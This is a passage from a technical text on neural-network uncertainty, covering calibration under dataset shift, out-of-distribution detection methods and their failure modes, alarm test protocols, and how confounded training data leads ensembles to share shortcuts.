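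In tests on text classification, the method lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also needed up to 20% fewer labels to include the right answer 99% of the time. On most datasets, an ensemble of five members with two constants did better than an ensemble of 50 with one temperature. Unlike a temperature applied to the average prediction, the method also improved the ranking of cases by risk. When the 50-member ensembles trained on ten times as much data, their estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks, as it should.

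These tests used random splits of each dataset, so the held-out cases resembled the training cases. Such cases provide little information about how much members should disagree on an unfamiliar input. The value of *c*₂ that minimises the log loss on familiar text may be wrong for a new kind of text.

### Artificial corruption

A team can see how calibration changes under shift by recalibrating on familiar data and then testing on altered data. Ovadia and colleagues did this in 2019 with 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer only.

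All methods had a low ECE under weak corruption, but their ECE rose as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives the ECE over all 80 corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
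| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble held up best, and five members gave most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods were about as badly calibrated as the single network. Doubling the network's width did not help, but Abe and colleagues later found a wider network that matched an ensemble on new photographs.

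The ranking of the methods depended on the data and the score. On shifted handwritten digits, variational inference was best, but it was hard to train on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on ads and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories that describe each ad. On this task, the ensemble had the best median Brier score (0.366, compared with 0.385 for the single network) but no advantage over the single network in ECE (0.100 compared with 0.097). Temperature scaling made both of the single network's scores worse.

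### Natural shift and pretrained networks

Blurring a photograph poorly imitates how images change with a new hospital or camera. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. Their test data included mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from other hospitals and wildlife photographs from new locations.

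Ensembles still helped in 2025, but the main change since 2019 is the use of foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to a specific task. Classifiers built from them were consistently better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. According to a separate comparison of model sizes, this gain came from pretraining rather than size. The best overall results came from ensembles of three adapted foundation models.

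Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective adjustment for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration data and label each one as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With temperature scaling, the textures raise the temperature, which makes the network less confident on every input. This improves calibration on shifted data, where accuracy is lower, but often makes the network underconfident on familiar data. For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both kinds of data.

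The timing of temperature scaling involves a similar trade-off. Scaling each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, but worse calibration on familiar data, than scaling the averaged prediction. A team therefore has to decide which kind of data matters more to its safety method.

Hekler and colleagues found that lower confidence also explains some of the apparent robustness of recent networks. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt and two other recent pretrained networks were underconfident, whereas older networks tended to be overconfident. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the recent networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the recent networks' initial underconfidence. This is weaker protection than having confidence that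 follows accuracy.

Recalibration can remove this accidental protection. Temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence of EVA, one of the recent networks, on familiar photographs, but it raised the ECE on the two strongest levels of corruption by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no scaling.

Pretraining is thus a good reason to expect better calibration under shift, but a model being larger or newer is not. In four medical imaging tasks, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under increasing cloud cover. Temperature scaling on clear images barely changed the ECE under cloud, and ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence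 under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy.

### Why tested shifts do not bound the error on others

Suppose a driving network makes a prediction for each of 1,000 foggy images with 90% confidence, and 900 of the predictions are correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on these images is zero. In snow, it could have the same confidence and be right 90% of the time or never, and the results in fog are consistent with both. To bound its calibration error in snow from the foggy images alone, a team has to assume something that connects the two conditions, such as that the network's mistakes have the same causes in both.

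A network can become miscalibrated when the mix of familiar inputs changes, even if no new kind of input appears. Suppose half the foggy images in a test set are easy and half are hard, and the network correctly classifies all of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. If it reports 90% confidence on every image, it is calibrated on the set as a whole. On a road with only hard images, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

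The Brier score does obey a bound in this situation, because it is an average of penalties that are never negative. If no combination of input and correct label becomes more than *k* times as common, the average penalty can grow at most *k*-fold:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{new}} \le k \times \text{Brier}_{\text{tested}}$$

In the example, hard images become twice as common and the score rises from 0.18 to 0.34, just below the limit of 0.36. If snow never occurs in the test data, no finite *k* exists and the bound disappears. (When a team knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight its test cases to match.)

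Benchmarks show that a calibration method that works well on one kind of shift may not work well on another. Energy-based calibration, which adjusts the temperature for each image, had performed best on artificially corrupted images. On the natural shifts tested by Roschewitz and colleagues, plain temperature scaling with the same texture photographs did at least as well. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to an image's distance from familiar ones, helped considerably on mammograms but made some calibrators worse on tissue slides.

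A team should therefore report each shift separately, since an average over 80 corruptions can hide the one that matters. It also has to allow for small samples, because shifted data are often scarce. One scanner in the mammogram test supplied only 498 images. With 15 equal bins and a confidence of about 80%, a perfectly calibrated network would show an ECE of about 5.5% on that scanner by chance alone. If the team uses some shifts to choose its method or temperature, its scores on those shifts will be too optimistic, so it should keep at least one other kind of shift for the final test.

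## Testing whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs

The squashed bug on the envelope has no correct label among the ten digits, so nobody can check whether the network's probabilities for it are calibrated. A team can still test whether the uncertainty estimate is higher for such inputs than for familiar ones, as an alarm requires. Many methods assume that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In high dimensions this assumption can fail because of how networks extrapolate, where high-dimensional data lie, which differences the learned features leave out, and which directions the training data do not cover.

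### How a ReLU network extrapolates

Most image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives such a network's confidence towards 100%.

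The proof starts from the fact that, as long as the same units stay on, each label's score is a linear function of the input. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of label *k* is

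$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

with a fixed slope *s_k* and a fixed constant *a_k*. The label with the steepest slope takes the lead, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α. The softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two labels respond to the input in exactly the same way in that region, which is practically always true.

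Suppose the scores are 0.3α for "cat" and 0.1α + 1 for "dog". At α = 5 they are equal and the confidence is 50%. At α = 20 "cat" leads by 3, which gives it a probability of 95%. At α = 50 it leads by 9 and the probability is 99.99%. Temperature scaling divides the lead by a constant, so the confidence still rises towards 100%, but at larger values of α. Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. When an input is far from all of these examples, every score is close to zero, so each of *K* labels gets a probability of about 1/*K*.

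The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up forever. But the effect also appears within the valid range. Hein and colleagues brightened images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median scaling factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixels back to valid values, the network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

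They also trained networks to give equal probabilities to all labels on noise images. Average confidence on noise fell to 10%, but a search near each noise image still found versions with an average confidence of 98.5%. Training on the worst version found near each image reduced that second figure to 11% and lowered confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. Confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object but resemble the training data more closely than noise or house numbers do.

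Combining several networks does not help if they all extrapolate towards the same label. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on artificial data with two features and two overlapping classes. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how densely each class fills the space. Most training points lay within 30 units of the centre, and the unfamiliar test points lay 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units from it.

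All six methods were reasonably well calibrated near the data. At both distances from the data, however, the two ensembles and dropout gave an uncertainty of about zero regardless of how much training data they had, and the evidential network's uncertainty was also close to zero in most cases. The Gaussian process and the mixture model were more uncertain away from the data, as intended.

In both main datasets, one class does dominate far from the centre, so a confident extrapolation can be right. In a further test, both classes had the same distribution and the correct probability was 50% everywhere. Only the mixture model was still highly uncertain far from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three artificial datasets. Deep ensembles also did disagree more about house numbers than about familiar photographs. But the study shows that these methods can fail when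 they extrapolate, even in two dimensions.

### Where high-dimensional data lie

Another approach is to model the inputs themselves. A generative model learns a probability density *p*(*x*) over images, and an alarm could flag images with a low density. But in high dimensions, the region of highest density may contain almost no data.

Consider a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour photograph. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The sum is therefore close to 3,072 and the distance is close to √3072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The log density is

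$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

so it is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet samples practically never land near the centre, because there is so little room there. Halving the distance to 27.7 raises the log density by 1,152 nats, but it divides the available volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about *e*²¹²⁹. The smaller volume outweighs the higher density by a factor of about *e*⁹⁷⁷.

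The typical set is the region where almost all samples fall. If *H* is the entropy, which is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over samples, the typical set contains the points for which

$$\bigl|-\log p(x) - H\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for a small tolerance ε. For the Gaussian it is a thin shell with a radius of about 55, which excludes the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density of all, but no sample ever looks like it.

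They suggest that the same effect explains a puzzling failure. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 give pictures of house numbers a higher density than their own training photographs, yet never produce anything that looks like a house number. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020), even a plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 fails in this way. With low density as the alarm, its AUC for house numbers was 0.02. (Guessing gives 0.5, so this ranking is almost perfectly reversed.)

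The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags batches of images whose densities are too high or too low. It averages −log *p* over a batch and measures how far that average is from the average for the training data. The threshold is set by repeatedly resampling familiar held-out images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

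The test needs a batch of images, which is a drawback when a doctor has only one scan. A deeper problem is that it reduces each batch to one number, and very different images can produce the same number. With a model trained on images of clothing, the test could not detect letters even in batches of 25. With a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average density closer to that of the training data than new faces did.

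Wang and colleagues describe an artificial input that shows the weakness. It consists of 1,536 copies of the same pair of numbers, whose squares add up to 2. Its squared distance from the centre is exactly 3,072, so it passes as a typical Gaussian sample, although a random sample would never repeat itself like this.

Their own test checks for leftover correlations of this kind. Its simplest version, which uses only a linear model of the pixels, had an AUC of 0.95 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. For celebrity faces the AUC was only 0.67, worse than the 0.77 from low density. If simple pixel statistics can separate two collections of images, a detector that also separates them may not be detecting new kinds of object.

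### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring the distance between images, since shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its values without changing what it shows. Many detectors therefore compare features, the numbers in a network's last hidden layer. But training only favours features that help separate the labels, and those may include shortcuts. A classifier of red apples and green pears might need only colour. A red car would then get the same features as a red apple, a problem researchers call feature collapse.

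Distance-aware networks try to prevent it with a two-sided condition on the map *f* from inputs to features:

$$L_1\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large jump in the features. Researchers usually encourage both properties with residual blocks, which add a correction *g*(*x*) to their input, so that *f*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*). Spectral normalisation limits how much *g* can stretch distances. If *g* stretches them by at most a factor *c* below 1, the block multiplies every distance by a number between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*. With *c* = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart end up between 5 and 15 apart.

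This argument works for a block that keeps the number of dimensions the same, but image classifiers reduce it, for example from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that no map to fewer dimensions can satisfy the two-sided condition everywhere. Such a map would place a continuous, one-to-one copy of the larger space inside the smaller one, which topology rules out.

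Smith and colleagues also describe how to find inputs that collapse. At any image, the 512 features respond to at most 512 independent directions of change. That leaves at least 2,560 directions in which a step of length ε changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². After each step, the search picks a new direction of this kind that does not undo the earlier steps. After 1/ε steps, the image has moved a distance of about 1, but the features have changed only by an amount proportional to ε, so smaller steps can make that change as small as desired.

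In practice, teams often allow *c* to exceed 1 because it works better, which removes the guarantee even for a single block. Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for these networks' good results. Reducing an image's resolution discards fine detail but keeps coarse structure. They prove that, under certain conditions, a normalised block preserves part of the difference between two images that differ mainly in coarse structure. They could not prove that these conditions hold through all the layers of a real network. If the explanation is right, these networks are more likely to miss unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones only in fine detail.

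*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the evidence for distance-aware networks. Its method, DDU, trains a classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per label to the classifier's features. DDU treats an image as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians. The table gives the AUC for detecting two kinds of unfamiliar images with networks trained on CIFAR-10. DUQ and SNGP are earlier distance-aware networks.

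| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Entropy of an ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU, using one network, matched the five-network ensemble on house numbers and came close on the harder CIFAR-100 images. DUQ did worse than the entropy of an ordinary single network's predictions.

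### Directions that never varied

Accurate Bayesian inference does not necessarily avoid these problems, even though it considers every network consistent with the data. The carefully sampled Bayesian networks described earlier did badly under distribution shift, and *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

In a well-known collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every image. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight, and the product is 0 whatever the weight is, so the training data contain no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior, and each network sampled from the posterior has a random value for it. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets the weight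 to 0 instead.

Suppose a faulty scanner sets 100 of these pixels to 1, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The signal to a unit in the first layer then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. In the network from ordinary training, the signal does not shift.

Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel these shifts, because a ReLU unit sets negative signals to 0 but leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit whose signal would have been 0 now has an average output of about 0.4, and this error passes on to the next layer. In a model that is linear in its weights, the shifts would cancel and the average prediction would stay the same.

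The argument extends to any direction in which the training inputs never vary, as with the earlier linear unit trained only on inputs of 100 ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to handwritten digits. The noise hurt the Bayesian network but not the ordinary one when it was added along the 50 directions in which the digits vary least. It affected both networks about equally when it was added along the 50 directions in which the digits vary most.

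The loss of accuracy can be large. A Bayesian network classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinarily trained network, although it was more than five points better on unaltered photographs. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout largely avoid this loss because their members are trained in the ordinary way. Without a penalty on large weights, however, the weights that the training data do not determine keep their random starting values.

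The proposed repair is a prior that takes the inputs into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights of a unit in the first layer get the prior covariance

$$\alpha\,\Sigma + \varepsilon I$$

with a small ε. (For networks that scan an image with small filters, Σ describes patches of the images.) A direction that never varies contributes nothing to Σ, so the weights along it have a variance of only ε and stay close to 0. This improved the Bayesian networks on most kinds of shift and made them competitive with deep ensembles, but on low-contrast photographs they still did worse than ordinary training. The experiments used only small networks.

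Random weights in unexplored directions reduce accuracy on shifted inputs, but they also make the sampled networks disagree, which could trigger an alarm. The repair sets these weights close to 0, which removes both effects. A team therefore has to decide whether the network should ignore a lit corner pixel or flag it.

### Whether uncertainty measures unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than any of these mechanisms. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its labels fits an input, and feature distance concerns whether the input produces unusual features. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio

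$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar source})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar source})}$$

Familiar data alone determines only the denominator of the ratio. The numerator depends on which other inputs might arrive, so even a perfect generative model of the familiar data would not be enough to compute the ratio.

In one experiment, a classifier trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. It was then shown dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, because training had not required it to distinguish the two. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

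To separate the causes of failure in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treat its remaining error as the lowest that any detector using those features could reach, though strictly this holds only for linear detectors. Even for the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUC was more than five points below perfect on a set of unfamiliar images similar to ImageNet.

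Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they could not identify the useful features. In four ImageNet networks, computing the Mahalanobis distance along only the most useful feature directions raised its AUC by over ten points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one set of these images made detection worse on others.

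Uncertainty about the label could be high on familiar images and low on unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one reasonable label, so networks are often unsure about them. The AUC for telling these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, detectors based on the label scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when thresholds were set to let 95% of familiar images pass. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a detector based on its uncertainty missed over 90% of the examples from two other collections of text.

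Several popular remedies had serious drawbacks. Li and colleagues trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a large collection of outside images. This improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar ones. They also tried adding an "unfamiliar" label. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that learned this label from cups and skyscrapers could detect bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

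They also reject epistemic uncertainty as a general solution. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior narrows to a single model and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with a Laplace approximation on the last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs did get worse as the training data grew.

Training data narrow the posterior only in the directions they explore, so the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image stays uncertain however many images are added. By contrast, familiar images probably vary along all of a network's features. With enough data, any uncertainty computed from those features can therefore shrink towards zero, even for a new kind of object whose features overlap with those of an old one.

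These methods can still be useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many kinds of image generally improves detection, and the oracle's results show that large models' features contain most of the information needed. A detector that catches only 40% of unfamiliar images can be worthwhile as one safeguard among several. Uncertainty about the label is the right quantity for deciding when to withhold doubtful answers on familiar kinds of input. However, the evidence shows that low uncertainty does not prove that an input is familiar.

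Recent results also show that the performance of feature-distance methods varies widely between implementations. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested detectors on house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs and noise, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The average AUC was 0.679 for the plain Mahalanobis distance, 0.897 for the distance to nearby training examples, 0.883 for a deep ensemble and 0.948 for Ray's own detector. On house numbers alone, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.607, whereas DDU, which also fits Gaussians to features, had reached 0.979 with a different network.

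Ray's detector combines features from an early and a late layer and rescales them to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. A small network then merges this distance with two other scores. The comparison with the two plain distance methods gives Ray's detector an advantage, because its underlying classifier was 93.1% accurate and theirs was 87.1% accurate.

The small network was also trained on 5,000 pictures of house numbers before being tested on other house numbers. A version trained only on noise had an AUC of 0.922 on house numbers, compared with 0.937 for the best version, so training on house numbers probably explains little of the result. But 0.922 is the relevant figure for a team that wants to know how the detector handles a kind of image it has never seen.

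Ray also found that a popular technique for pulling each label's features closer together lowered the average AUC from 0.948 to 0.937. These figures come from one training run per version. In a separate check with five runs, the average AUC had a standard deviation of 0.009, so the difference could be due to chance.

### A test protocol

A team can test its alarm on several kinds of input that are likely to cause failures for different reasons. The table gives examples for the machine that reads zip codes.

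| Test inputs | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the training data | Random noise, a photograph of a street | Alarm |
| Near the training data but of a new kind | Handwritten letters | Alarm |
| Familiar kinds in new conditions | Digits from a new scanner | Alarm if the network's errors increase |
| Familiar but ambiguous | A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 | No alarm for unfamiliarity, though deferral may be sensible |

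Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data deserve the most attention. Simple pixel statistics can be enough to detect inputs that are very different from it, so the team should use such a check and the network's plain confidence as baselines. The new detector is useful only if it does better than these baselines.

The team then chooses a false-alarm rate and sets the threshold using only familiar held-out inputs. For a rate of 1% and 10,000 held-out digits, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. The team reports the share of each kind of unfamiliar input that triggers the alarm. This share is more informative than the AUC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting house numbers but missed 78% of them at a false-alarm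 rate of 5%.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one envelope in 1,000 carries something other than digits, and the alarm catches 40% of these at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 envelopes, it catches 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. People who check the alarms may soon stop taking them seriously. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only about 100 false alarms, but the alarm would probably also catch fewer of the unfamiliar envelopes.

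As in tests of calibration, the team should not use any example of the kind of input reserved for the final test to train the detector or choose its features and settings. If the team has noise, street photographs and letters, it can tune on two kinds, test on the third, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. The lowest of the three detection rates is a better guide to performance on new kinds of input than the average, though the next kind may be even harder to detect. The team should also repeat the test after each retraining, because additional familiar data can make the network more accurate but the detector less sensitive.

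## Checking for confounded training data

Suppose a team trains a network to detect a lung disease in scans from two sites. The diseased scans all come from a specialist hospital, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and the healthy scans all come from a screening clinic, whose scanner prints no mark. The site affects both the patients' health and the presence of the mark, so it is a confounder. The mark is a shortcut because it predicts the disease in these data but would not at a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody.

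Two rules fit the training data perfectly, one based on diseased tissue and the other on the mark. They disagree only when a scan has one feature without the other, as when a sick patient at the clinic has a scan that shows diseased tissue but no mark. The training set has no such scans. A network that has learned the mark rule would classify this patient as healthy, perhaps with 99% confidence, because its softmax reflects only the features it uses. Held-out scans from the same two sites have no such conflicts either, so the network would pass accuracy and calibration tests on them.

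Medical data are often confounded. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites diagnostic networks that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it. A network that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs does worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

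D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. Their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks, in which case the most accurate network for those photographs has to use the ink. In the lung example, a network that ignores the mark could be just as accurate, but the training loss does not favour it.

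### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyses this situation with a two-region example. A hidden fair coin, *J*, has landed on 0 or 1. In region 0, every label is a separate coin flip, independent of *J*. In region 1, every label equals *J*. All training cases come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

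The lung example has the same structure for someone with no medical knowledge. Region 0 contains the scans where tissue and mark agree, region 1 contains the scans where they conflict, and *J* determines which feature goes with the disease. The training data contain no information about *J*, so its two values remain equally likely. For a new label *Y* in region 1 and training data *Dₙ* with *n* cases, the epistemic uncertainty is

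$$I(J; Y \mid D_n) = \log 2 \quad \text{for every } n$$

which is 1 bit. A single observation from region 1 reveals *J* and reduces the uncertainty to zero.

This contradicts the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data. The usual formula classifies the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of data from region 0 reduces it. It cannot be aleatoric either, because someone who knew *J* would have no uncertainty. The paper therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds.

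| Kind of uncertainty | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Two patients have identical scans but only one is sick | Nothing, as long as the scan is the only input |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | The network has seen few examples of a rare form of the disease | More scans from the same sites |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Tissue and mark always occur together | Scans from a source where they occur separately |

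The paper points out that common procedures treat "reducible" uncertainty as reducible by more of the same data, though it accepts that many researchers would say the word only ever meant reducible by some data. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the usual source, which would waste the whole budget here.

More data from the training distribution can increase epistemic uncertainty. In an experiment where the data could have come from either of two Gaussian processes that behaved identically on the training region, epistemic uncertainty rose by about 25%, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, as the number of training points grew from 2 to 32. The added points made the two processes' predictions for the test input differ more but gave no reason to prefer either one.

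Real data may contain a few exceptions to the confounding, such as a sick patient who happened to visit the clinic. If a share η of cases are exceptions and labels are always right, the first exception is enough to tell which explanation is correct. The chance that *n* cases include no exception is (1 − η)ⁿ, which is also the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The table shows this for one exception per 10,000 cases.

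| Training cases | Average remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 |

Samples well below 10,000 therefore achieve almost nothing. The paper proves a similar result for noisy labels. If each label in region 1 has a probability ε of being wrong, at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty remains as long as

$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

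With 10% noise and one exception per 10,000, this holds for up to about 7,800 cases. By contrast, if the team deliberately collects a single case from region 1, the uncertainty falls from 0.531 to 0.211 bits, just as it did after one flip for the box of bent coins.

These figures apply to ideal Bayesian inference that considers both rules from the start. An ordinary network may learn less from an exception. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that large networks may memorise the few cases without the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features.

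### Whether ensemble members share a shortcut

An ensemble could reveal the confounding if some members learned the tissue rule and others the mark rule, because they would then disagree about the sick patient at the clinic. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* that each member picks up different spurious correlations, whose effects partly cancel when the ensemble averages the predictions. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that different irrelevant features cause different errors under shift, so using more of them reduces the effect of each.

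On Malinin and colleagues' weather data, averaging ten models reduced the typical temperature error from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees in familiar climates and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees in colder, unfamiliar ones. The larger gain in unfamiliar climates fits their argument, but averaging also cancels errors unrelated to shortcuts.

D'Amour and colleagues provide more direct evidence that members can differ. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seed. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, but it varied far more on most tests designed to expose shortcuts. In another task, they measured how closely the models' associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy.

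Other experiments suggest that ensemble members often share a shortcut because training favours simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph in each image. One class paired 0s with cars, and the other paired 1s with trucks. After training, shuffling the digits between images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. The networks relied only on the digits and remained confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. Ensembles did not solve the problem when one feature was the simplest, though they helped somewhat when several features were equally simple.

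In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence on a few input directions with more realistic images, including birds against land or water. Lee and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, then tested them on every combination of bird and background. On the worst combination, an ensemble of two separately trained networks was right only 34.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

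The two positions are compatible if ensemble members learn different shortcuts when several are about equally easy to learn, and the same shortcut when one is much easier. A mark that always appears in the same corner is probably much easier to learn than the appearance of diseased tissue. The team's ensemble members will therefore probably all rely on the mark, and disagree little even where they are all wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) gives the same warning about ensembles in engineering simulations.

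Even ensemble members that rely on the same shortcut can disagree when it is missing. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In some versions, they added red, green or blue to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images to indicate the class, either across the whole image or in a single corner pixel. They then measured disagreement on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data. The table describes the 20% of zeros on which the ensemble was least confident.

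| Training images | Accuracy on uncoloured digits 1–9 | Disagreement about zeros |
|---|---|---|
| No colour | 97% | Varied widely |
| Whole image coloured, in every image | 41% | Near the maximum, with each member almost certain |
| One coloured pixel, in every image | 68% | Raised at first, then members began to agree |

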